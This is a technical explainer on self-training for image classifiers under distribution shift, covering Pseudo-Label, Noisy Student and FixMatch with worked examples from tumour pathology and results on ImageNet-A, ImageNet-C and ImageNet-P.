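# Self-training under distribution shift: what pseudo-labelling, FixMatch and Noisy Student gain over source-only classifiers

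## What self-training does when the data change

Self-training uses unlabelled data to help train a classifier. A model trained on labelled examples predicts labels for unlabelled ones, and training then continues with these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true. The method is attractive where labels cost much more than raw data. It is also attractive, but considerably riskier, where the unlabelled data come from a different setting than the labelled data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Adapting to the new setting without any labels from it is called unsupervised domain adaptation.

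### A tumour detector at a new hospital

A classifier that sorts small patches of lymph-node microscope images into tumour and normal might be trained on patches labelled by pathologists at a few hospitals, then used at another. The new hospital has different patients and a different staining protocol, which gives the same kind of tissue different colours. Labelling new patches would take pathologists many hours, whereas unlabelled slides accumulate during routine work.

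Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested this situation in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. Their tumour dataset, Camelyon17, has about 456,000 labelled patches from five hospitals (some of them only for tuning and scoring) and another 600,030 unlabelled patches from the hospital where the classifier has to work. The labelled training patches come from the source distribution, and the new hospital's patches come from the target distribution. A source-only classifier, which learns only from the labelled source data, classified 90.6% of patches correctly at the source hospitals and 82.0% at the new one. Self-training on the unlabelled patches is meant to recover some of this difference. Its gain is the self-trained model's target accuracy minus the source-only classifier's, in percentage points, and can be negative.

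Data can change in several ways. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label.

- Under covariate shift the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$, the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. A new scanner makes darker images, say, but any particular image still deserves the same diagnosis.
- Under label shift the class proportions $p(y)$ change while $p(x\mid y)$, the look of each class, stays the same, as when a screening clinic sees fewer tumours of the familiar kind.
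- Under subpopulation shift the classes keep their names but the mix of subgroups changes, so that a tumour subtype that was rare at the source hospitals may be common at the new one.

Real data rarely shift in only one way. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of Covid-19 in *RLSbench*. The share of infected patients changed over the epidemic, which looks like label shift, but treatment protocols, the age of the infected and the virus itself also changed.

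### Few labels, or labels from the wrong place

Self-training became known in semi-supervised learning, where only a small part of a dataset is labelled and the rest comes from the same distribution. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) describe the usual test in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. Researchers take a fully labelled dataset such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), discard most of the labels, and compare a model that uses the unlabelled remainder with one that ignores it. In their own experiments, pseudo-labelling, which the next part explains, cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 20.26% to 17.78% with 4,000 labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the error fell from 12.83% to 7.62% with 1,000 labels.

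In semi-supervised learning, more labels would solve the problem, but in domain adaptation labels may be abundant and still come from the wrong distribution. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) formalise this difference with a small mathematical model in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*. Each input has one feature that predicts the label everywhere and a spurious feature that predicts it only in the source data and is noise in the target data. Because the spurious feature is easier to learn, a source-only classifier relies on it, even with an infinite supply of labelled source examples.

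Success in semi-supervised learning is therefore weak evidence that a method will adapt to a new distribution. Without shift, a model's mistakes on unlabelled data resemble its mistakes on held-out labelled data, so the held-out data can be used to estimate how accurate the pseudo-labels are. The mistakes also tend to be scattered, because they come from having too few labelled examples. As an example of shift, suppose that tumour patches at the source hospitals happened to have a pinker stain than healthy ones. At a hospital that stains everything pink, the classifier would label a whole kind of healthy tissue as tumour, probably with high confidence, and its excellent score on source patches would not reveal the problem.

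Even a mild version of the mismatch can do harm. Oliver and colleagues report that semi-supervised methods can get drastically worse when the unlabelled data contain a different set of classes from the labelled data. They give the example of someone who has a few labelled pictures of each of ten people and adds many unlabelled pictures of strangers.

### Pseudo-Label, step by step

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, described what is still the simplest form of self-training for neural networks. One training step goes as follows.

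1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled ones (Lee used 32 and 256).
2. Run the current network on the unlabelled batch and take the class with the highest predicted probability as each example's pseudo-label.
3. Compute the loss on both batches, multiply the unlabelled part by a weight, and update the network.
4. Discard the pseudo-labels. The updated network makes fresh ones at the next step.

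The loss, with Lee's sum over classes folded into $\ell$, is

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\ell(y^m,f^m)\;+\;\alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{m=1}^{n'}\ell(y'^m,f'^m).$$

$f^m$ is the network's output for the $m$-th of $n$ labelled examples, and $y^m$ is that example's true label. The primed symbols are the outputs and pseudo-labels for the $n'$ unlabelled examples. $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the true label or pseudo-label.

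In Lee's basic setting, the weight $\alpha(t)$ is zero until training time $t=100$, rises linearly to 3 at $t=600$, and stays there. The start is slow because an untrained network's guesses are mostly wrong. Lee warns that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled data, while too low a weight wastes the unlabelled data.

Lee's original has no confidence threshold: every unlabelled example counts, however unsure the network is about it. Later users added one. Oliver and colleagues already describe the method with a threshold in 2018, and Sagawa and colleagues put one into their version to make the comparison with FixMatch, a later relative of Pseudo-Label, fairer. With a threshold $\tau$, an unlabelled example contributes

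$$\mathbf{1}\{\max_y p(y\mid x)\ge\tau\}\cdot\ell(\tilde y,\,p(\cdot\mid x)),$$

where $p(\cdot\mid x)$ holds the network's predicted probabilities and $\tilde y$ is the pseudo-label. The term is the ordinary loss if the top probability reaches $\tau$, and zero otherwise. They still divide the sum by the size of the whole unlabelled batch, so a batch in which few examples pass has little influence. Their weight on the unlabelled part rises from zero to its full value over the first 40% of training. The same caution persists in current work. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), which deals with classifiers of positive and negative reviews, pseudo-labels need a probability of at least 0.95 and enter only in the last two of five passes through the data.

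Lee argues that a network can learn from its own guesses because training on the top guess pushes predictions towards certainty, which has the same effect as minimising their entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes). That moves the boundary between classes out of crowded regions and into the gaps. The argument relies on the cluster assumption, that classes form clumps with sparse regions between them. When Lee trained with 600 labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the entropy on unlabelled digits fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067 and the test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. With 100 labels, the error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%.

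All those digits came from one distribution. At the new hospital, tumour and normal patches may well still form separate clusters, but the source-only boundary may start in the middle of one of them. Self-training can then lower entropy just as easily by moving the boundary out of the wrong side of that cluster.

### Ninety confident mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a source-only classifier labels 1,000 patches from the new hospital and gets 700 right. A confidence threshold keeps 600 of the 1,000 labels.

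| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Below the threshold | 190 | 210 | 400 |
| All patches | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The threshold removed 210 of the 300 mistakes, raising the share of correct labels from 70% to 85%. It also removed 190 correct labels, and each of the 90 confident mistakes that remain now counts as much as each of the 510 remaining correct labels.

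The network gives one of the 90, a normal patch, a 95% probability of tumour. If a pathologist had labelled it normal, the loss would be $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$, which would push the network strongly to change its answer. With the pseudo-label "tumour", the loss is $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.05$, which pushes the network slightly towards more certainty. After the update the probability might be 0.96, and the patch passes the threshold again at the next step. The probabilities for similar patches that were at 0.90 also rise, and those patches start to pass too.

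A model that fits all 600 pseudo-labels perfectly but leaves its other answers unchanged still gets 700 right, so any gain must come from answers that change. If training on the 600 corrects 60 of the wrong answers below the threshold and makes 20 of the right ones wrong, the score is 740, a gain of 4 points. With those numbers reversed, the score is 660 and the gain is −4. The result depends heavily on where the 90 mistakes lie. If they are scattered among correctly labelled patches of the same kind, the correct labels may outweigh them. If they are nearly all darkly stained normal tissue, the model has no contrary examples of that kind and learns to repeat the mistake.

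This is usually called confirmation bias, which Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. They describe a model that becomes more confident in its errors and therefore harder to change. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, their plain version of pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.40%. Adding mixup, which discourages overconfidence by training the network on blends of two images and matching blends of their labels, reduced the error to 7.16%.

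With only 500 labels, mixup was no longer enough, and the error was 32.10%. A batch of 100 images held about one true label on average, so pseudo-labels far outnumbered true ones. Their remedy was to put a minimum number of truly labelled images into every batch. This makes sense without a shift, but it is less reassuring in the hospital case, where the true labels all come from the source hospitals. If those hospitals have no darkly stained normal tissue, adding more of their labelled images to each batch gives the model no examples that contradict the 90 mistakes.

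Confirmation bias "remains the primary failure mode" in domain adaptation, according to *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026). In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of object detectors under shift, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) describe the same loop, in which noisy pseudo-labels distort the features a model learns, and the distorted features produce noisier pseudo-labels in the next round. Much current work focuses on choosing pseudo-labels better. The method in *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026), for instance, ranks pseudo-labels by margin (the lead of the top class over the runner-up), starts with a small selection balanced across classes, and gradually expands it.

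### Why every method needs an assumption

Better selection can't solve the problem in general. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that under some natural-sounding conditions, no algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed without labels from the target.

The proof constructs two cases that no learner can tell apart. In both, the data lie on a fine grid of points on a line. The source data sit on the odd points, all with label 0, and the target data sit on the even points, which all have label 1 in one case and label 0 in the other. The learner receives the same labelled source sample and unlabelled target sample in both cases. The target error rates of any classifier it produces therefore add up to 100% across the two cases, so in at least one of them the classifier does no better than a coin toss.

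Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point appears in both source and target, so the labels never clash. The inputs are also about as similar as they could be, at least for a classifier that can only cut the line at one place. An unchanged labelling rule and similar inputs are therefore not enough. A companion theorem shows that an unchanged labelling rule and one simple classifier that does well on both distributions are also not enough if the inputs are far apart. Similar inputs and such a shared classifier are enough, but in that case even a learner that just fits the labelled source data has a guarantee, and self-training may have little left to add.

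Another of their examples shows that adaptation can either help or hurt with the same source data and unlabelled target inputs. Let the input be a number between 0 and 1. Source examples are spread evenly over the whole range, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above that. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The classifier has to pick a single cut-off and predict 1 below it. A source-only classifier picks 0.7, which gives a 10% error on the source, and so predicts 0 for every target input. An adaptation method that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target moves the cut-off to 1 and predicts 1 for all of them. If the true target labels are 1, accuracy on the target rises from 0 to 100%. If they are 0, it falls from 100% to 0. This method uses reweighting rather than self-training, but self-training faces the same difficulty because the unlabelled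 inputs are identical in both cases.

For the tumour classifier, think of a dark texture that appears on no source slide and on many of the new hospital's. It could be a tumour subtype or a residue of the stain, and unlabelled slides alone need not settle which. Self-training in effect bets that the source-only classifier's confident answers are mostly right on the target and that images which look alike share a class. Garg and colleagues, in their study of contrastive learning, also assume that source and target have the same class proportions and the same best possible classifier. (Where the proportions differ, methods need a separate correction.)

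Unlabelled target data can still provably help. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, and the labelled source sample can stay at its ordinary size.

### What goes into a gain

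To compute a gain, experimenters withhold the labels of some target examples from training and use them only for scoring. On the tumour images of Sagawa and colleagues, the source-only classifier scored 82.0% at the new hospital. Noisy Student, a form of self-training that keeps its pseudo-labels fixed throughout a training run, scored 86.7%, a gain of 4.7 points. Pseudo-Label, which uses a confidence threshold, scored 67.7%, a loss of 14.3 points, even though its unlabelled slides came from that same hospital. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the source-only classifier and 8.2 for Pseudo-Label.

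The source-only classifier that scored 82.0% was trained with strong augmentation, meaning heavy random changes to the colours and other properties of the training images. Without augmentation, the source-only classifier scored 70.8%. Both self-training methods also used the augmentation, so 82.0% is the fair comparison. Measured against 70.8%, Noisy Student would appear to gain 15.9 points and Pseudo-Label to lose only 3.1, but those differences would include the effect of augmentation.

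Oliver and colleagues found that a weak baseline had also inflated a reported gain in semi-supervised learning. An earlier team had reported that the Π-Model, which trains a network to give consistent answers for altered copies of an image, cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%, or 22.5 points. When Oliver's team ran it on their own network and tuned the labels-only baseline as thoroughly as the method, the error fell from 20.26% to 16.37%, or 3.9 points. The stronger baseline accounts for nearly four fifths of the difference between the two gains.

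## Noisy Student on the ImageNet robustness tests

Noisy Student, which gained 4.7 points on the tumour images, became known for its results on photographs. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) applied it to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The best model reached a top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class gets the highest probability) of 88.4%, two points above the previous best, even though labels were already plentiful. The gains were much larger on three test sets of corrupted or unusually difficult images, which is why the method matters for distribution shift.

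### The algorithm

Noisy Student uses fixed pseudo-labels from a finished teacher, whereas Pseudo-Label updates its labels at every step using the network being trained. In preliminary experiments on ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that continuously updated labels worked less well, which they attribute to the network's poor predictions early in training. With 1.3 million labelled images, they could train a good teacher before making any pseudo-labels.

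1. Train a teacher on the labelled images. The first teacher was EfficientNet-B7, a network with 66 million parameters from a family that runs from B0 (the smallest) to B7.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled images, with all noise switched off, and store its predictions as pseudo-labels. The images came from JFT, an internal Google collection of about 300 million, whose own labels the team ignored.
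3. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with noise switched on. The student was EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million parameters.
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2. The best model came out of the third round.

Many JFT images don't belong to any ImageNet class, so the team filtered them. A B0 network trained on ImageNet predicted a class for each image, and the team kept only images whose top probability was above 0.3. For each class, they took up to 130,000 images with the highest probabilities, and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. The resulting set had 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.

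The student minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f^{\text{noised}}(x_i,\theta^s)\big)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(\tilde y_i,f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde x_i,\theta^s)\big),$$

where $f^{\text{noised}}$ is the student's prediction under noise and $\theta^s$ stands for its weights. The first sum runs over the $n$ labelled images and the second over the $m$ unlabelled ones, with $\tilde y_i$ as the teacher's pseudo-label. Written this way, the two kinds of image count equally. In practice the team put both kinds into one batch and averaged the loss over it. They used 14 unlabelled images per labelled one in the first two rounds and 28 in the third, so pseudo-labels supplied more than 90% of the terms.

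The pseudo-labels were soft, meaning that each one held all the teacher's class probabilities instead of only the top class. In the hospital example, if the teacher gives a normal patch a 95% probability of tumour, a hard label trains the student towards 100%, while a soft label trains it towards 95%. The student still learns the mistake with soft labels, but isn't trained to be more confident in it than the teacher. When B0 was both teacher and student, hard labels on low-confidence images could lower accuracy, but soft labels didn't. With a larger teacher, hard labels sometimes did as well as soft ones or slightly better.

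### What the noise does

With soft labels, a student that reproduces its teacher's probabilities exactly gets no further training signal from the unlabelled images, so it isn't obvious how the student could become better than the teacher. Xie and colleagues argue that the noise makes the student's task harder than the teacher's was.

Noisy Student adds noise to both the student's input images and its network. RandAugment, a form of strong augmentation, applies two random operations to each image, such as rotating it, shearing it or changing its contrast. If the teacher labelled a clean photograph "swing", the student has to predict "swing" for a tilted, washed-out copy. In the network, dropout switches off a random half of the units in the final layer, and stochastic depth skips whole layers at random, with a probability that reaches one fifth at the last layer. The teacher labels images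 with all its units and layers active, so it behaves like an average over many networks with parts missing. The student has to match that average with some of its own units and layers switched off.

To measure the effect, the team trained EfficientNet-B5 students with B5 teachers for a single round and removed the noise in stages, but only for the unlabelled images, to keep the labelled part of the training the same. The figures are top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

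| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Without augmentation, dropout or stochastic depth | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| With noise on the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Without noise, the gain shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.3 in the larger experiment and disappears in the smaller one. Adding noise to the teacher also lowers accuracy, presumably because it makes the pseudo-labels worse. The training loss showed no overfitting to the 130 million images, which suggests that noise does more than stop the student from memorising wrong pseudo-labels. The differences are small, and the table has one figure per setting with no spread between runs. In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues report 84.9% instead of 85.1% for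 the full method.

The true labels also mattered. A B0 student trained only on pseudo-labelled images scored 72.6%, against 77.3% for labelled images alone and 77.9% for both together. Xie and colleagues interpret the low score as a sign that JFT images differ a lot from ImageNet's. A student can also benefit from a teacher weaker than itself. A B0 teacher with 77.3% accuracy produced a B1 student with 79.5%, slightly above the 79.2% that B1 reaches on labelled images alone. Repeating the process helped as well. The three rounds with L2 students gave 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%, although the last round also doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images.

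These scores are all on ordinary ImageNet images. The paper reports no ablation on the harder test sets, so the noise's contribution to robustness remains unmeasured.

### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They removed every image that either version classified correctly or for which it gave the right class more than 15% probability. People then picked clear pictures from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly downloads, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after a limit on repeated kinds of confusion, and 80 after the manual selection. The finished set has 7,500 images. Ordinary classifiers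 usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The metric is top-1 accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the other two sets by altering ImageNet's own validation images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, among them blur, snow, fog and sensor noise, at five severities each. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, an early deep network. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, with top-1 error rate $E_{s,c}$,

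$$\mathrm{CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. An mCE of 28.3 is therefore not a 28.3% error rate.

ImageNet-P tests how stable a classifier's predictions are under small changes to an image. Each of its ten perturbations turns an image into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by shifting the picture one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the chance that the top prediction changes from one frame to the next or, for the noise perturbations, from the clean image to a noisy one. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations and scaled so that AlexNet again scores 100. It does not measure accuracy,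 so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a perfect flip rate of zero.

### Where the improvements start from

The abstract of the Noisy Student paper compares its results with the best earlier ones. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 61.0% to 83.7%, mean corruption error on ImageNet-C falls from 45.7 to 28.3, and mean flip rate on ImageNet-P falls from 27.8 to 12.2. All three starting figures are for ResNeXt-101 WSL, a Facebook network with 829 million parameters that was trained on Instagram pictures and their hashtags before ImageNet. The 86.4% on ordinary ImageNet is for a related model, FixRes ResNeXt-101 WSL, which corrects for differences in image resolution between training and testing. The starting figures for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P come from Orhan (2019), *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*.

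Noisy Student differs from the Facebook models in almost everything, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the extra images, the source of their labels and the test resolution. Noisy Student's scores of 28.3 and 12.2 are for images 299 pixels wide. At 224 pixels, the resolution used for the earlier results, its scores are 30.0 and 14.2.

A better comparison uses the same network. The team also trained EfficientNet-L2 on labelled ImageNet images alone, again with RandAugment, which gives a source-only classifier.

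| Test | Best earlier model | L2, labelled images only | L2, Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 accuracy | 86.4% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A, top-1 accuracy | 61.0% | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE at 224 pixels | 45.7 | 47.5 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE at 299 pixels | – | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P, mFR at 224 pixels | 27.8 | 27.2 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet-P, mFR at 299 pixels | – | 23.7 | 12.2 |

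Noisy Student raises L2's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 2.9 points, whereas moving from B7 to the much larger L2 without self-training adds only 0.5. On ImageNet-A the gain over the labels-only L2 is 34.1 points. The abstract gives 22.7 because it compares against the Facebook model, which was well ahead of the labels-only L2 on that test. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy at 299 pixels rises by 11.2 points, from 66.6% to 77.8%. On ImageNet-P, accuracy rises from 81.6% to 86.4% and the flip rate roughly halves.

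Model size therefore can't explain the improvements, and neither can augmentation of the labelled images. Both versions of L2 were trained with RandAugment, which includes brightness and contrast changes that also occur in ImageNet-C, and rotations and shifts that also occur in ImageNet-P. The remaining differences are self-training and 81 million extra photographs, and the same-size comparison can't separate their effects.

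### Extra photographs or self-training?

Orhan measured the effect of extra photographs without Noisy Student. A smaller ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone had an accuracy of 79.3% and an mCE of 66.6, while the same architecture pretrained on hashtagged Instagram photographs had 82.2% and 51.7. The Instagram photographs therefore added 2.9 points of ordinary accuracy, as much as Noisy Student added to L2, and cut the corruption error by 22%. Noisy Student cut it by 37% at 224 pixels. The difference is wider for the flip rate, which fell by 16% with the Instagram photographs and by 48% with Noisy Student. The two networks started from very different levels, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

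The large Facebook model and the labels-only L2 have almost the same ordinary accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%, but score 61.0% and 49.6% respectively on ImageNet-A. The architectures differ, but much of that gap plausibly comes from the Facebook model's wider range of training photographs. Noisy Student also trained on a wider range than the labels-only L2.

It is less clear how many unlabelled photographs Noisy Student needs. With B4 as teacher and student, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 83.2% with labelled images alone, 83.9% with a sixteenth of the filtered photographs added, and 84.0% with all of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that a larger network would make better use of the rest. The private JFT collection was not essential, at least for ordinary accuracy. B7 scored 86.2% with photographs from the public YFCC100M collection and 86.4% with JFT, up from 85.0%.

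Noisy Student's unlabelled images came from JFT, a third distribution, rather than from ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C, and the improvements on those tests are a by-product of training on it. This differs from adaptation in the hospital example, where the unlabelled slides come from the hospital that will use the classifier. JFT may contain scenes much like those in ImageNet-A, but outsiders can't check because the collection isn't public.

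The teacher also doesn't have to label shifted images, which is the hardest part of adaptation. It labels clean web photographs, most of which it can probably recognise, and the student then trains on altered copies with the same labels. A teacher that had to label fogged photographs would make the mistakes that adaptation is supposed to remove. The ImageNet results therefore don't show how well Noisy Student works with unlabelled target data, which the WILDS 2.0 and RLSbench experiments test.

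### Effective robustness

A classifier that gets better at ordinary photographs usually gets better at unusual ones as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to know when a method achieves more than that. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted a curve $\beta$ to the 78 standard ones, which had no extra data and no special robustness training. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on a shifted test set from its ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever the model achieves beyond the prediction:

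$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. They also define relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings to a given model, which is the same quantity as the gain over a source-only classifier. A useful method should score above zero on both, since a model can rise above the curve simply by losing ordinary accuracy faster than shifted accuracy.

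Their cleanest test is ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that three of them had collected with Rebecca Roelofs to match the original ImageNet test set as closely as possible. Noisy Student L2 has 88.3% accuracy on the original test set. The curve predicts a drop of 8.6 points, to about 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. That is real but small, and several Instagram-trained networks did slightly better, at about 1.5. Networks that another team had self-trained on YFCC100M photographs scored between 0.3 and 1.2. More data alone does not guarantee effective robustness, since a ResNet-101 trained on JFT images with their labels scored −0.2.

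Noisy Student stands out more on video. Taori and colleagues took single frames from video clips, looked at up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and counted a clip as correct only if the model classified every one of them correctly. Noisy Student's effective robustness was 2.4 points on one such set and 7.4 on another. No other model with extra training data combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on these tests. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading pixel changes also had substantial effective robustness, but on one of the two sets they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks without that training. The video results agree with the halved flip rate on ImageNet-P. Training on noisy copies of an image could plausibly explain both, though no ablation has tested this.

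Taori and colleagues do not report Noisy Student's effective robustness on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C, but their findings suggest that much of its 34-point gain on ImageNet-A comes with its higher ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, so models weaker than ResNet-50 score near zero and stronger ones improve very fast, by at least 8 points for each additional point of ordinary accuracy. At that rate, Noisy Student's 2.9-point gain in ordinary accuracy would account for about 23 of the 34 points. This estimate is rough because the rate is based on ordinary accuracy on the 200 ImageNet-A classes, while the 2.9 points are for all 1,000. The corruption results are also weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts, because effective robustness on corrupted images correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 across the models with extra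 data or robustness training.

Later models that learned from captioned images also reached high accuracy on ImageNet-A. In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues reported 77.1% for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned web images. CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was only 76.2%, while ResNet-152 scores 77.8% on those images but 6.1% on ImageNet-A. A year later Yu, Wang and colleagues at Google reported 90.2% on ImageNet-A for CoCa, which also learned from captions. That is above Noisy Student's 83.7% and about level with the human estimate. Neither CLIP nor CoCa had trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs for these scores. Other researchers trained the Noisy Student network further on unlabelled images from the test sets, so that it adapted to them directly rather than gaining robustness as a by-product.

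## FixMatch and its move from few labels to new domains

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) designed *FixMatch* for semi-supervised learning with very few labels, sometimes only four per class. It trains a network on distorted images, as Noisy Student does, but updates its pseudo-labels continuously, as Pseudo-Label does. Other researchers soon tried it on new domains, and it is still a common starting point. *SemAlign* (2026), for example, builds on it to train classifiers for unseen domains from a partly labelled set of images.

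### One training step

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a larger batch of unlabelled ones (64 and 448 in most of the original experiments).
2. Alter the labelled images weakly and compute the ordinary loss against their true labels.
3. Make two versions of each unlabelled image. The weak view is a slightly shifted and sometimes mirrored copy. The strong view has heavy random distortions of colour, contrast or geometry, followed by Cutout, which blanks out a square.
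4. Run the network on the weak view. If its highest class probability reaches the confidence threshold, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image for this step.
5. Run the network on the strong view, compute the loss against the pseudo-label, add it to the labelled loss, and update the network.

Training a network to give the same answer for differently altered versions of one input is known as consistency regularisation. FixMatch combines it with pseudo-labels in the loss

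$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ell\big(y_b,\,p(\cdot\mid\alpha(x_b))\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\mathbf{1}\{\max_y q_b(y)\ge\tau\}\;\ell\big(\hat q_b,\,p(\cdot\mid\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big).$$

Here $x_b$ is one of $B$ labelled images, with true label $y_b$, and $u_b$ is one of $\mu B$ unlabelled images. The functions $\alpha$ and $\mathcal{A}$ apply weak and strong augmentation. The network's predicted probabilities are $p$, its prediction on the weakly augmented image is $q_b=p(\cdot\mid\alpha(u_b))$, and $\hat q_b$ is the most probable class in $q_b$. The confidence threshold is $\tau$, the weight on the unlabelled loss is $\lambda$, and $\ell$ is cross-entropy. Sohn and colleagues used $\tau=0.95$, $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=7$ on every dataset except ImageNet.

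Suppose the network gives the weak view of a tissue patch a 97% probability of tumour. This passes the threshold, so "tumour" becomes the pseudo-label. If the strong view gets only 60% for tumour, the loss is $-\ln 0.60\approx 0.51$. Pseudo-Label, which trains on the same view that it labels, would have a loss of $-\ln 0.97\approx 0.03$ and learn almost nothing from this patch. A second patch gets 80% for tumour on its weak view, which is below the threshold. It adds zero to the loss whatever the network predicts for its strong view, but it still counts among the 448 images in the average.

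If the first patch is really normal tissue, the larger loss is a disadvantage, because it teaches the mistake more forcefully than Pseudo-Label would.

Lee raised the weight on pseudo-labels slowly, but FixMatch keeps $\lambda$ constant. Sohn and colleagues found a gradual increase unnecessary, perhaps because few predictions reach the 95% confidence threshold early in training. More images then pass the threshold as the network becomes more confident, which has the same effect as raising the weight.

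### Results with few labels and no shift

The original FixMatch experiments used the standard semi-supervised setting, in which labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are averages over five choices of labelled images. The network trained only on labelled images also used strong augmentation.

| Labels on CIFAR-10 | Labels only | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
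| 40 | 35.5% | 88.61% |
| 250 | 58.1% | 94.93% |
| 4,000 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Pseudo-Label, which the team ran in the same code, scored 50.2% with 250 labels, less than the labels-only network.

With 40 labels, FixMatch's results were unstable: five runs on the same labelled images, with different random seeds, had error rates between 5.5% and 13.3%. With one label per class, accuracy depended on which images were labelled. FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when the labelled images were typical of their classes, but stayed at 10%, chance level for ten classes, when they were outliers. The unlabelled images were the same each time, so FixMatch needs labelled images that resemble the unlabelled ones. Source data from another hospital may not meet that condition, even with thousands of labels.

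The team tested the threshold on a single set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. The middle columns describe the pseudo-labels at the end of training.

| Threshold | Images that pass | Wrong labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.05% |

A higher threshold gives more accurate labels but fewer of them. On this dataset, any threshold from 0.75 upwards worked about equally well, since nearly all images passed and nearly all labels were right. But the best value depends on the task. On ImageNet, FixMatch lowered the threshold to 0.7 and raised the weight $\lambda$ to 10.

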